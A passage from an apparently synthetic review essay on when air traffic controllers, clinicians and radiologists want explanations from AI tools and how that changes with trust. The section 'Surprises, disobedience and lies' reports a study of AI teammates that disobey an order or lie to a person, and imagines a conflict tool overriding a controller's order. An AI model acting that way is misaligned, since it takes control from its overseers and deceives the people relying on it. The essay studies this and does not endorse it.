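| Ensure safety | She needs to know whether the advice is safe | Strong demand |
| Detect bias | The tool deals with the higher aircraft first, though the lower one is equally urgent | Strong demand |
| Resolve disagreement | She thinks a single turn would be enough | Four |
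| Improve the advice | She alters the advice slightly to suit the traffic | Four |
| Balance objectives | The advice might disrupt another sector | Four |
| Calibrate trust | She doubts the advice because the system is new to her | One, and two more on demand |
| Confirm agreement | The advice matches her own assessment | One, on demand only |

A controller who agrees with the advice has little to gain from hearing the reasons for it. All eight controllers would accept an advisory they agreed with, seven of them without an explanation. Some who had decided against an advisory saw no need for an explanation either. One said they mostly don't need reasons for advice they reject, and another, who was already correcting the advice, could "see the problem" without help. These answers make sense if an explanation is worth the time only when it might change what the controller does. The reason for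 the tool's second manoeuvre could help a controller choose between her single turn and the tool's two manoeuvres, but if she has already decided, she will probably act before she reads it.

The drawback is that an explanation shown only on request will help a controller more when she has doubts than when she is confident and wrong. One controller thought an explanation could completely change their decision, especially if the tool had detected something they had missed. But a controller who has missed an aircraft doesn't know it, so she has no particular reason to ask.

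The controllers most wanted explanations for goals they considered less important. They ranked ensuring safety first, with a median rank of 1.5, and informing others and writing reports last, at 9.5 and 9.25. One controller called these last two tasks "more suited for managers". A designer who set priorities only by the number of requests would start with a tool for paperwork. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant, although a sample of eight could reveal only very large differences.

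None of the eight had used the system they were discussing. Two had only heard about AI from the news or friends, and the others mostly knew it from tools like ChatGPT, which may have shaped what they expected a machine's explanation to be like. They also answered at their own computers, with no traffic to watch. A log of how often controllers press a "Why?" button during a shift would be better evidence. But *Solution space path planning* (2026) describes machine-learning methods as still far from operational use in air traffic control, so the closest substitute for now is a simulator.

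### Advice that differs from the controller's plan

MAHALO, a European research project, studied whether a tool for resolving air traffic conflicts should solve them the way the controller would or show the reasons for its advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports simulations testing this with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, with usable data from 32.

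Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that found conflicts and suggested a turn. The advice came from one of three models. A personal model imitated the controller's own earlier solutions, a group model imitated all the controllers' solutions, and an optimised model did not use their preferences.

The researchers also varied the display. The simplest version showed the new heading as a line. A fuller one added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict. The fullest also had a text explanation, which included how far apart the two aircraft would be when they passed. Controllers could accept the advice, nudge the heading, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. In Sweden they could also reject the advice.

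In three of the four combinations of country and traffic scenario, the choice of model affected how much controllers agreed with the advice. The choice of display had no main effect on any measure.

| Agreement with the advice | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Italy (18 controllers) | Optimised above personal and group | No main effect |
| Sweden (14 controllers) | Personal and optimised above group | Personal and group above optimised |

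The personal model, meant to give advice in each controller's own style, did not come first everywhere. In the Italian scenario A, the optimised model did better, and controllers even rated its advice as more like what they would have done. Westin and colleagues suspect the personal models were the problem. They had too little data to train these properly, so they pieced each one together from six solutions to the same conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned and in which direction. An earlier project, MUFASA, avoided this problem by showing sixteen controllers disguised replays of their own solutions. The controllers accepted these more readily than other advice and responded to them faster.

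A controller's preferred distance between aircraft was a better guide. Westin and colleagues compared controllers whose usual distance was close to the optimised model's target with those whose usual distance was further from it. As the display became fuller, the first group generally responded to the optimised advice as well as before or better, while the second generally responded worse. In the Italian scenario B with the fullest display, the typical controller in the first group left the planned distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the second altered it by 2.57 nautical miles.

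The researchers formed these groups after seeing the data and made many comparisons, so the pattern needs confirming, but it has a plausible cause. Suppose the controller likes to keep ten miles between aircraft, and the text shows that the tool is aiming for seven. She might have accepted the turn if she had seen only a line on the screen, but after reading the text, she knows the gap is smaller than she likes and widens it.

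An explanation can therefore serve its purpose even when it lowers agreement. Westin and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for understanding and not expect acceptance to follow. However, their experiment can't show whether the altered decisions were better. A wider gap gives more room for error but requires a longer detour, and the controllers' ratings don't show which mattered more.

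The advice may also have needed little explanation. In both Swedish scenarios, when controllers saw personal advice only as a line, the middle half of their ratings for "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" were 5 or 6 out of 6. An experienced controller can often work out the reason for a turn from the turn itself. One controller said in an interview that the advisory alone might already give them a clue to the tool's intention.

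The MAHALO team later turned its results into design guidelines. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, describe four kinds of AI, depending on whether it does what the controller would do and whether she understands why. Their results favoured the kind they had labelled "Confusing AI", which does the right thing for reasons the controller can't see. They conclude that explanation is most valuable when the controller and the system disagree *and* she doesn't understand its advice. They also recommend showing advice before the controller has decided what to do, when it can still influence her.

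"The right thing" here means roughly what the controller would have done herself, so agreement with the tool is a weaker reason to skip an explanation than disagreement is to ask for one. If neither she nor the tool has accounted for a storm that has closed part of the sector, they will agree, and by this guideline she needs no explanation. The quiz teams made a similar error when they took an AI's matching answer as proof that their own was right.

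### One second to understand a proposal

The ARTIMATION project compared the AI's solution alone with a heat map and a storyboard. It set out to make AI "more acceptable, by making it more explainable", according to Shahina Begum of Mälardalen University, quoted in *Building trust in air traffic management AI*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

Most of the controllers who tried the displays preferred the bare solution, without an explanation. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) reported the first results, in which eight of nine experts preferred it. The project's final analysis, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues), covered 21 people. All eleven experts chose the bare solution. Of the ten students, who were about to finish their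 training, six chose it, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard.

The first nine experts also rated each display from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Average rating by nine experts | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
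| Understood why the tool proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| Understood why the tool proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| Would like to use the tool in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

The explanations made the solutions harder to take in, and the experts did not feel they understood the reasons any better. The experts may therefore have been rejecting these two designs more than explanation in general. The heat map's coloured areas made it hard to pick out the aircraft's paths, and it used red, which controllers associate with situations that need immediate action. Some experts thought the storyboard belonged on a second screen.

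The experts also expected to have no time to read the displays in a real sector. "ATCOs have one second to understand the proposal by a tool," said one. In the experiment they had far longer, since each display stayed up for at least thirty seconds and they had no other traffic to handle.

The evidence that the explanations increased trust is thin. In the first results, the experts felt slightly more confident with the heat map than with the bare solution, and Hurter and colleagues concluded that more explanation raises trust, but in the final analysis they found no significant difference in trust between the displays. An index of attraction based on participants' brain activity was somewhat higher among experts for the storyboard than for the bare solution. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the experts may have liked the storyboard instinctively and turned against it on reflection, but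 the difference in the index was small enough to be due to chance.

Several experts thought the tool would not help with two aircraft but might be useful with three or more, and that they would accept its advice more readily when they were busy. But the heat map took longest to read in complex conflicts, so a busy controller would be most inclined to accept advice when it was hardest to check. One expert was reluctant to accept any solution but their own, because if it went wrong they might be "out of the loop" and unable to recover quickly.

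### Surprises, disobedience and lies

A controller needs a plan of her own to disagree with the tool, but she can be surprised without one if the tool departs from its usual behaviour. In the interviews, six controllers wanted to know why the tool had given different advice on two conflicts that looked alike. One wondered whether they had missed a difference between the conflicts. A controller can't settle this from the tool's track record, because she no longer knows which earlier cases the new one resembles.

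Controllers also wanted a reason when the tool put the higher aircraft first. They thought of several, such as the higher aircraft being faster or reaching the conflict a second sooner. The actual reason affects what they should expect from the tool next. If it orders aircraft by speed, it will put the lower one first whenever that one is faster, but if it always favours the higher aircraft, it has a fault. One controller said that knowing the reason would help them extrapolate to other situations, so explaining one odd case can make up for some missing experience.

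An AI teammate with more freedom can surprise people in more serious ways. In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment in which 156 participants responded to scenarios about a human or AI teammate. Explaining its behavior increased people's trust in an AI that had disobeyed an order, but reduced their trust in one that had lied.

The two cases may differ in what the explanation reveals. If the conflict tool could send instructions to aircraft itself, and it ignored a controller's order that would send one into a storm, the explanation would show that ignoring the order served her purpose better than following it. An explanation for a lie confirms that the system deceived her, and she has to take that explanation on the word of the same system.

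Zhang and colleagues found that participants' gender and ethical outlook also influenced how they saw the AI. The experiment measured trust and perceived effectiveness among people who reacted to a scenario online and had nothing at risk. They could not check the AI's excuse for disobeying, so a false excuse might have worked just as well.

An AI can also give a wrong explanation for correct behaviour. Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, used simulated rides in a self-driving car to study how riders' trust was affected by errors in the car's explanations of what it was doing and why. He found that the effect depended on the driving context. He also argues that designers should stop treating all riders and situations alike. In his example, a grandmother and her sixteen-year-old grandson may want different things from the same car, and both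 may want something different in a blizzard than on a sunny afternoon.

If a self-driving car drives well but gives a wrong explanation, its rider could conclude either that only the explanation is faulty or that the car misread the road and was lucky. An air traffic controller would face the same uncertainty if a tool gave sound advice but cited an aircraft that had already left the sector. She would have to check the advice herself, and the explanation would have slowed her down.

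### Novices, experts and a robot builder

Five of the eight controllers said they would find explanations unnecessary if they doubted an unfamiliar tool. One argued that distrust would bias them against any reasons the tool gave. Another thought the system might need to give a more detailed explanation to convince them. Only one wanted explanations to become more comfortable with the tool.

Fennedy and colleagues nonetheless present explanations as a way to build trust. The five answers don't rule this out, because most controllers would have rejected the doubtful advisory and solved the conflict themselves. They had a safe alternative and no time to get to know the tool, and they might welcome an explanation in a classroom. But the answers are evidence against the idea that an explanation can persuade a sceptical controller during a conflict.

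The ARTIMATION students trusted the advice more than the experts did and rated all three displays as more acceptable. In the debriefings, experts tended to assume that their own solution was the better one, while students treated the tool's solution as equal to their own. The students also said more often that unexpected advice made them doubt themselves. This doubt could help a student correct a mistake, but it could just as easily lead a student to abandon a good solution for a worse one.

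In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used the video game Minecraft to test whether explanations help novices more than experts. A person and an AI robot had to work together to build a house from 89 objects. The robot collected and crafted materials, and only the person could build. They couldn't talk to each other, but the person could always see the robot's view of the game.

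The researchers compared three displays. The first gave no further information. The second added a status line, a short phrase describing what the robot was doing and what it inferred the person was doing. The third showed the decision tree the robot used to choose its actions, with the current branch highlighted. Strictly speaking, the status line provides transparency more than explanation, since it gives no reasons.

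In the first study, 48 people watched recorded games. The researchers paused each game every two minutes to ask questions about it. People were equally aware of what was happening with all three displays. Both the status line and the tree helped them understand how the robot made decisions. On this evidence the tree was the best explanation, because it also helped them predict what the robot would do next.

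In the second study, 30 players aged 18 to 23, all with at least twenty hours of Minecraft experience, built the house alone and then with the robot. The researchers used the solo times to divide them into 17 experts and 13 novices. Novices finished faster with the status line than with no explanation, but the tree did not speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing than when it left this out.

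Paleja and colleagues think the experts could already predict the robot, which the researchers had tuned to be helpful, so reading about its decisions distracted them from building and gave them little new information. This resembles the case of the controller who gets the advice she expected. Everyone was new to this robot, however, so the study compared levels of skill at the task, not familiarity with the system. The researchers also split participants into experts and novices only afterward, which left small groups.

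Novices and experts alike rated the same robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it came with the decision tree than when it gave no explanation. The Minecraft experts therefore liked a teammate whose explanations slowed them down, while the air traffic controllers disliked explanations partly because they expected to be slowed down. The controllers know the consequences of losing half a minute, and they may be better judges of such delays than people playing a game. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) measures preference alongside performance, workload and trust in a spaceflight simulator. Experiments of this kind can show where operators' preferences don't match their results.

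Paleja's players could not choose whether the explanations appeared. If they had been given a "Why?" button, an expert could have ignored it and built at full speed, and a novice could have used it until the robot became predictable. The slowdown is therefore evidence against explanations that are always on the screen, but weaker evidence about explanations on request.

### Questions for training and for the record

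All eight controllers said explanations had been very important in their own training. Instructors pause the simulator to explain, and after a session with live traffic they may write down or draw what they saw. Trainees can also ask questions, but some hold back. One controller said that if the instructors think a question is foolish, "you'll still be judged". Counting trainees' questions would therefore underestimate what they need to know. Trainees might ask a machine more freely, as long as they didn't expect their instructor to read the log.

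Controllers who wanted to learn from the conflict tool were mostly thinking of hard cases. One described an aircraft that has to climb through the paths of three others, all coming from different directions, and wanted to understand how the tool would choose the headings. Another pointed out that, without an explanation, nobody can tell which factor or factors produced a solution, so the lesson is hard to apply elsewhere.

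A clever solution may be unwelcome during live traffic even if the controller understands it. One controller saw "no room for creativity" in live traffic, because creativity makes a controller unpredictable to the rest of the team. Controllers prefer solutions that their colleagues will accept without discussion. If the tool suggests something unusual, it has to explain the suggestion to the controller, who may then have to explain it to the controller in the next sector. The experiments with one person and one machine leave out this second explanation.

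Five of the nine experts in ARTIMATION's first trial were interested in using such tools for training, for example to compare how different controllers would solve the same conflict. Two warned against introducing them too early, because trainees might copy the tool before developing their own strategies.

Some developers already keep detailed explanations out of live work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an AI controller that records how it classified each conflict, which strategy it chose from a ranked list, and how that strategy changed the aircraft's plans. Instructors and controllers can replay the record step by step and compare the AI's choices with expert judgement. The developers think this much detail would be an unnecessary burden during routine operations.

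Reports were the only purpose for which every controller interviewed wanted explanations, but much of what they wanted was help with writing. They suggested that AI could transcribe recordings, replay the traffic and cite the relevant regulations. One pointed out that it is hard to express yourself clearly when you are in shock. Two insisted that the report should include their own point of view, and one of them also liked the idea that AI could write it "in a way that protects me".

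A report written to protect the controller may not explain why anyone acted as they did. Suppose she accepted an advisory because she was too busy to think of an alternative, and the tool afterwards produces three reasons for accepting it. The reasons may be sound, but they weren't hers, and an investigator who reads them will not learn that she was overloaded. The unanimous demand for explanations in reports therefore includes two different requests, one for a record of the tool's reasons at the time and one for a persuasive case.

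### Which questions can wait

Five triggers account for most of what the controllers wanted to know. They differ in how well they survive time pressure.

| Trigger | A typical question | When the answer is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Why move both aircraft if one turn would do? | Before she acts |
| Surprise | Why is this advice different from last time? | Before she acts if the difference could affect this conflict, otherwise later |
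| Novelty | What does the tool take into account? | Mostly in training |
| Learning | How did it choose those headings? | In training or after the shift |
| Accountability | Why was this the safest option? | Usually afterwards, but a supervisor may ask at once |

Most of the explanations that controllers commonly asked for in the interviews can wait. Only half the controllers wanted explanations for disagreements, which have to be settled on the spot. The interviews therefore support giving explanations in debriefings more strongly than showing them on the radar screen.

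Even during live traffic, the time available for explanations varies. One controller wanted them at least two to three minutes before the conflict alert. On a quiet night, she could spend part of that time reading why the tool recommends moving both aircraft, and still turn one of them herself if she wasn't convinced. At peak traffic, she might be speaking to other pilots until the alert sounds, so she wouldn't ask for an explanation even if she disagreed just as much.

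This is why controllers in both the interviews and the ARTIMATION debriefings favoured explanations on demand. One proposed a "Why?" button to show a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar. Another would accept keywords, such as the two aircraft and the headings that keep them apart. A third wanted to see the explanation because they might mishear a spoken one.

Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that in time-critical situations it would be enough to show the distance the advice is meant to keep between the aircraft. This doesn't explain why the tool recommended one turn over another, but it gives the controller a single number to compare with the distance she normally keeps. The MAHALO controllers seem to have made this comparison when they altered the advice.

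## How the need for explanation changes as trust grows

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight controllers, none of whom had used the conflict tool under discussion, so their answers describe what operators expect to ask when they start using it. After a year with the tool, a controller has seen hundreds of advisories and knows how most of them turned out. Her need for explanations could have changed in three ways.

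The need for explanation may fade, as the pacemaker patients' need to check their pulse did. The controller would then press "Why?" often in the first weeks and hardly ever by the end of the year.

Operators may instead need explanations for different reasons as trust grows. In the first month, an operator might ask for an explanation to decide whether she can trust the tool, and a year later because it has found a solution she would like to be able to find herself. Counting her requests might not reveal this change, because she could ask just as often but ask different questions.

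The need for explanation may fade and then return. An operator might stop asking while the tool behaves as usual, then start again when it contradicts her plan or treats two similar conflicts differently. Her requests would come in bursts separated by long gaps.

All three could be true of the same controller, who might lose interest in routine safety margins, stay curious about hard cases and still want a reason for every surprise. It also matters whether "need" means the explanations she asks for or the ones that would improve her decisions, because an operator who trusts a tool too much will ask for fewer than would help her.

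### From "can I trust this?" to "what can I learn from it?"

Fennedy and colleagues sketch a version of the second hypothesis in three phases. In the first, explanations build trust. Trainees rarely question an instructor's expertise, but controllers don't assume that a new tool has expertise, and they want to know why it didn't choose the solution they had in mind.

Once the controller trusts the tool enough to work with it, she uses explanations to improve the decisions she makes with it. An explanation can help her choose between her judgement and the tool's when both seem equally good, or work out whether the tool has failed when an advisory looks wrong.

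In the third phase, which Fennedy and colleagues call coevolution, the controller and the tool both adapt. She might teach the tool by explaining why she accepted one advisory and rejected another. The main danger in this phase is too much trust. Under stress, a controller may accept advice that fits what she already believes without examining it closely. Fennedy and colleagues therefore want the system to adjust its explanations and its autonomy to her awareness of the traffic, the complexity of the situation and the AI's confidence.

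In that last phase, a "Why?" button would register a need that had faded, although the controller's decisions might be getting worse.

Fennedy and colleagues inferred these phases from a single session with each controller and did not observe anyone moving from one phase to the next. The first phase also fits their interviews poorly, because five of the eight controllers saw no use for explanations while they doubted an unfamiliar tool.

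The questions doctors ask each other are better evidence for the second hypothesis. *CheXplain* (2020) includes a survey of 39 referring physicians, who send patients for scans and act on the reports, and 38 radiologists. All but one of the referring physicians said they were likely or very likely to trust a human radiologist, yet they often wanted more than the report gave them, such as comparisons, or details in place of a vague description of an abnormality. Only a third of these physicians expressed trust in an AI radiologist, and lack of trust became the main reason for wanting an explanation from it.

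If physicians came to trust an AI as much as they trust radiologists, their questions might change in the same direction. However, the survey compared two kinds of colleague at one point in time and did not track anyone's trust as it grew. Physicians might also ask a trusted AI questions that they would never have phoned a colleague about, because an AI could answer immediately. They reported waiting between 15 minutes and a day to start a conversation with a radiologist, and only 56 percent of participants were satisfied with this.

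### What reading an explanation is worth

The rule below estimates what an explanation is worth for a decision that the controller has to make now. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, and it applies to an operator who would otherwise follow the advice:

value of reading = p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M − c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the explanation lets her catch the error, and L is the loss she avoids by catching it. An explanation can also lead her to reject good advice; f is the chance of that, and M is the resulting loss. Reading the explanation takes time c. The simpler rule behind the maze experiments was based on the assumption that checking always reveals an error and never creates one.

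Suppose d = 0.3, L = 100, f = 0.05, M = 20 and c = 1. If the tool is new to the operator and she thinks it is wrong 10 percent of the time, reading the explanation gains her an average of 3 from the errors she catches. She loses an average of 0.9 by rejecting good advice and 1 in time, for a net gain of 1.1.

| Situation | Chance of error (p) | Other changes | Value of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
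| New tool | 10% | None | +1.1 |
| Familiar tool, routine advisory | 1% | None | −1.7 |
| Familiar tool, surprising advisory | 20% | None | +4.2 |
| Routine advisory, reading takes no time | 1% | c = 0 | −0.7 |
| Routine advisory, errors cost ten times as much | 1% | L = 1,000 | +1.0 |
| The same at peak traffic | 1% | L = 1,000, c = 3 | −1.0 |

With the original values, reading the explanation stops being worthwhile once the chance of error falls below about 6.5 percent. This is the first hypothesis. When nearly all the advice is good, there are few errors for an explanation to reveal and many sound decisions it could lead the operator to abandon, so reading it has negative value even if it takes no time.

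The third hypothesis follows from the same rule, because p is the chance that the current advisory is wrong. After a year, she may estimate p at 1 percent for most advisories but 20 percent for one that sends an aircraft towards a storm. She should skip the explanation for the 1 percent advisories and read it for the 20 percent one, although her overall trust in the tool is the same in both cases.

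The need for explanation depends on the stakes as much as on the error rate. If an undetected error could do ten times as much harm, the operator should read the explanation for a routine advisory too, as long as she has time. Operators may therefore still need explanations from a tool they trust a great deal, particularly if no later safeguard would catch its mistakes.

Experience with the tool may also make an explanation more valuable, because a controller who has learned what the tool usually takes into account will notice more quickly when something is missing. Suppose the chance of error has fallen to 5 percent. Reading the explanation is worth −0.45 if she still catches 30 percent of errors from it, but +1.05 if she has learned to catch 60 percent.

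The rule can mislead her in two ways. First, she has to estimate p herself, and if she estimates 1 percent in storms when the true figure is 20 percent, she will skip the explanations she most needs. Second, the rule counts only the present decision. An explanation of a clever solution may also help her next week, and if that lesson is worth more than 1.7 to her, she should read it even when the advice is almost certainly right. This is the second hypothesis, restated in terms of the rule. She could usually study the explanation after her shift, when she is less busy, and even this need would fade for conflicts she had learned to solve as well as the tool does.

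### When the explanation takes too long to find

The rule assumes that an explanation is available, but an operator may have to rely on trust because nobody can explain the output to her in the time available. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that this can happen even when both sides are honest, want the explanation to succeed and communicate perfectly.

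They treat explanation as a search. Each side's knowledge is a network of concepts, and the explainer conveys a new concept by finding one that both sides know and building a path from it to the new one. In one of their examples, a molecular biologist wants to explain protein folding to a computer scientist. She could start from optimisation or energy states, which both of them know about, but she doesn't know which of her concepts the computer scientist shares, so she has to try them one by one.

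If the explainer's network contains N_R concepts and the two sides share N_K of them, the expected number of steps after a failed first attempt is:

E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

The first few shared concepts shorten the search the most. If the explainer's network has 100 concepts, the search takes an average of 50 steps with one shared concept, 10 with nine, and 5 with nineteen. The formula also implies that explainers who know more can be harder to follow. If the overlap stays at nine but the explainer's network grows to 1,000 concepts, the expected search grows to 100 steps. Truong and colleagues see this as a basic tension in AI, because the broad knowledge that makes a system valuable also makes its outputs harder to explain.

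At some point it becomes rational to give up. Suppose the controller believes that she and the tool share either nine concepts or none, with equal odds. After the first failed attempt, 99 concepts are left to try, so the chance that the next one works is half of 9/99, or 4.5 percent. If 30 more attempts fail, she should be nearly certain that they share none, because the chance of missing all nine shared concepts 30 times would be only about 3 percent. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is then 0.4 percent.

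If a successful explanation is worth 100 times as much to her as the effort of one step, she should stop when this chance drops below 1 percent, which happens after 22 failures. She might be wrong to think that there is nothing to find, because if the nine shared concepts do exist, she still has about a 9 percent chance of stopping before she reaches one.

If she were certain of the nine, every failure would leave fewer concepts to try, so the chance of success would rise from 9 to 13 percent over the 30 attempts. Truong and colleagues conclude that people who firmly believe in common ground will persist longer and are more likely to reach an explanation.

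The models' assumptions mostly make explanation easier than it is in real life. In the main model, every concept in the explainer's network connects directly to every other, and the listener accepts a path of any length. But one assumption makes explanation harder, because the explainer picks concepts without any hint of which ones the listener shares. People rarely explain things that way. A controller explaining a turn starts with the nearest aircraft because she knows her colleague is looking at it too. The designers of a conflict tool also know which concepts controllers share, so a caption about converging flight paths will usually make sense at the first attempt. The model applies better to an output caused by patterns that the operator's profession has no name for.

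Truong and colleagues treat the networks as fixed and leave the effect of one explanation on the next to future research. That effect matters a great deal by an operator's second year. If a month of explanations raised the number of shared concepts from one to nine, the average search would shrink from 50 steps to 10. Explanations would become quicker to follow as the operator came to trust the tool, so she might keep asking for them even though each was less likely to reveal an error.

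When the search fails, she has to reject the advice or accept it on trust. Truong and colleagues call trust an "inferior substitute" for explanation, because what she accepts on trust stays unconnected to the rest of her knowledge. She can follow an unusual heading, but she can't adapt the idea to different traffic or teach it to a trainee. They do see one advantage in trust, which is that people who accepted only what they could link to their existing beliefs would have a coherent picture of the world but might never expand it.

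They also warn that a language model could win trust with superficial explanations and so reduce people's demand for genuine ones later. Requests would then fall, as the first hypothesis predicts, even though the model's explanations hadn't justified that trust.

### Following the same people over time

Researchers would have to observe the same operators repeatedly to tell the three hypotheses apart. Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) combined repeated trust ratings with qualitative evidence in a case study, *User trust in intelligent systems*, but a trust rating alone can't show whether someone still wants explanations. An experiment would also have to let people choose when to see an explanation, and give some of them outcomes without explanations to separate the effect of experience from the effect of the explanations.

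*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows clinicians and developers who worked on an AI system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy. The developers wanted to find out what the clinicians needed the system to explain. They learned less than they had hoped from the first infant, because the system put the risk at 1 percent, which agreed with the clinicians' own conclusion.

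The second infant's case was more informative. The clinician was optimistic overall, but she and two colleagues had noticed some slightly worrying signs, and she wanted to compare her judgement with the system's prediction. The clinicians had finished examining the third infant and were confident that there were no signs of cerebral palsy. When the system gave a risk of 8 percent, they pointed at the screen and compared what they had seen with what it had detected.

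Like the air traffic controllers, these clinicians became interested in explanations when the system's answer differed from theirs or when they were unsure. They looked for a "perceived connection" between the output and their own assessments, which an account of the model's inner workings would not have given them.

The developers' team also spent three days observing how clinicians reached their judgements. Once, a clinician noticed something in a recording that her colleagues doubted. She replayed the snippet, pointed and made suggestive noises until they leaned forward and began to nod. She gave hardly any reasons in words, because her colleagues could see the evidence for themselves once they knew where to look. A system that pointed in the same way would help both a new clinician and one who had trusted it for years when they missed something.

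These cases fit the third hypothesis, but the developers were still changing the prototypes at the time, so the clinicians could not yet have seen a track record that might make them stop asking for explanations.

### Sepsis Watch

In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool that was never meant to explain itself, and brought it into the emergency department at Duke University's hospital. Sepsis, an abnormal inflammatory response to infection, is the leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States.

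The model calculated each adult patient's risk once an hour. A nurse from a specialist team followed the scores on an iPad and phoned the emergency physician about every high-risk patient. The physician then decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis.

The team did not try to explain the scores, for several reasons. Experts often disagree about which patients have sepsis, and nobody fully understands how it develops. US regulations also promote the same treatment whatever the cause, so a physician who had confirmed the diagnosis would have had little use for the model's reasons. Doctors also already relied on blood tests without knowing exactly how laboratories produce the results, because they know how often the tests are wrong and because regulators oversee the laboratories.

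The team found other ways to earn trust. It trained the model on data from the hospital's own patients and presented both successes and failures at staff meetings. Four clinical experts who had helped design the system tried it during a three-month silent period before launch. Nurses then received individual training, and a committee met monthly to hear the staff's concerns. The team also registered a clinical trial in advance and discussed turning the system off if care did not improve. It told staff on a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, partly inspired by drug labels, that the model gave no rationale for its scores, and warned them not to use it in intensive care without further evaluation.

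Sendak and colleagues believe that trust in a technology comes from relationships more than from any technical feature. With Sepsis Watch, emergency physicians heard about a patient from a nurse who could discuss the case with them, and did not see the display themselves.

Clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot, but they adjusted over time. Fennedy and colleagues, by contrast, expect operators to start out sceptical. Where trust starts too high, operators may ask more questions as they gain experience.

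The nurses also developed an unplanned habit of reading the patient's record before phoning a physician, so that they could present the full clinical picture and answer questions. One interviewee called this "due diligence". Physicians still wanted reasons, and the nurses found them in the record because the model offered none. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need to be explainable but a model's outputs do not, and that it takes considerable work to get from an output to an explainable decision.

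This is weaker evidence for the first hypothesis than it may seem. At the threshold for a high-risk warning, only about one warning in five was correct. Experience could not have brought the chance of error down to 1 percent, and the team never intended anyone to act on a score without checking it. The staff could do without explanations because they could check the score against the patient's record and at the bedside. The conflict tool's operator can similarly study the radar picture herself on a quiet night, but not at peak traffic.

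The account also cannot show whether the nurses' need for explanations from the model changed, because the model never gave them any. Most of the account comes from the people who built the system, although an independently funded anthropologist contributed interviews and more than thirty hours of observation. The clinical trial had not yet produced results.

### Radiologists who already use AI

Radiologists have more chances than most doctors to work with AI, through chest scans and mammograms, and some have done so long enough to have settled views. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists from hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich who had all used AI in clinical work or research.

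| What influenced trust or use | Radiologists who mentioned it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Time saved | 18 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 17 |
| The institution behind the system | 16 |
| Peer-reviewed evidence of performance | 11 |
| Colleagues' opinions | 10 |
| Clinicians' involvement in the design | 10 |
| Transparency | 9 |

These radiologists cared more about performance and reputation than about transparency. Those who wanted transparency wanted to know who had made the system and how, how it reached its conclusions, and what could make it malfunction. Most did not want the full technical details. Many compared AI to a CT or MRI scanner, which they know well enough to notice when something has gone wrong, even though they do not understand the physics.

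A radiologist can gain this kind of working knowledge once, during training, and use it when the system behaves oddly. If that knowledge is enough, experienced users would need few explanations of individual outputs but would still need to know how the system can fail. Time also limited what the radiologists would accept. Two said they wouldn't use even a very accurate program if it added eight or ten minutes to a scan, while three would give up some time if it helped patients. Three would tolerate some false alarms if they could check them quickly.

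Another group of radiologists gave explanation much more weight. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), 42 of 46 participants said explainability was necessary for trusting machine learning. The method may account for part of the difference, since endorsing explainability in a survey is easier than bringing it up in an interview. "Explainability" also has several meanings. When the researchers asked what would make a model explainable and trustworthy, most participants chose transparent data preparation, transparent model training and a way to give feedback. The first two describe how developers made the model, and a radiologist wouldn't need to read about them again for every scan.

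The survey participants were more interested in individual explanations when the model contradicted them. In that case, 16 residents and 10 senior radiologists said they would analyse the model's explanation, and only three participants said they would not trust its diagnosis at all. Many senior radiologists, unlike the residents, would also consult colleagues or the literature. Experience may therefore reduce an operator's dependence on explanations, independently of trust in the AI, by giving the operator more places to look for an answer.

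Galsgaard and Buch studied radiographers and radiologists at two Danish hospitals and describe a new kind of expertise that these staff develop alongside AI, which includes learning when to trust it, question it or override it. Staff would ask fewer questions over time whether they had gained this skill or merely become complacent, but the skilled ones would ask about the right cases. A hospital could tell them apart by logging which outputs each person queried over several months and comparing these with the outputs that turned out to be wrong. The interviews and surveys of radiologists can't show this difference because they record what people say at one moment. The records from coding agents do compare users across hundreds of sessions, but the published figures cover approvals and interruptions, and a developer who interrupts an agent may be correcting it without wanting an explanation.

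## How trust without explanation goes wrong

A controller who has used the conflict tool for a year and no longer asks for its reasons may be making a sensible choice. Some philosophers would say she never needed them. Durán and Jongsma, whose view Buijsman discusses, argue that a doctor can justifiably trust the chemotherapy dose an AI system recommends if the system is reliable, even if nobody can explain the dose. Buijsman replies that a person usually decides how to use the system's output, so the system's accuracy doesn't by itself determine how accurate the decisions will be. The doctor's trust may also rest on a track record that no longer describes the system, or that never covered the task she now uses it for.

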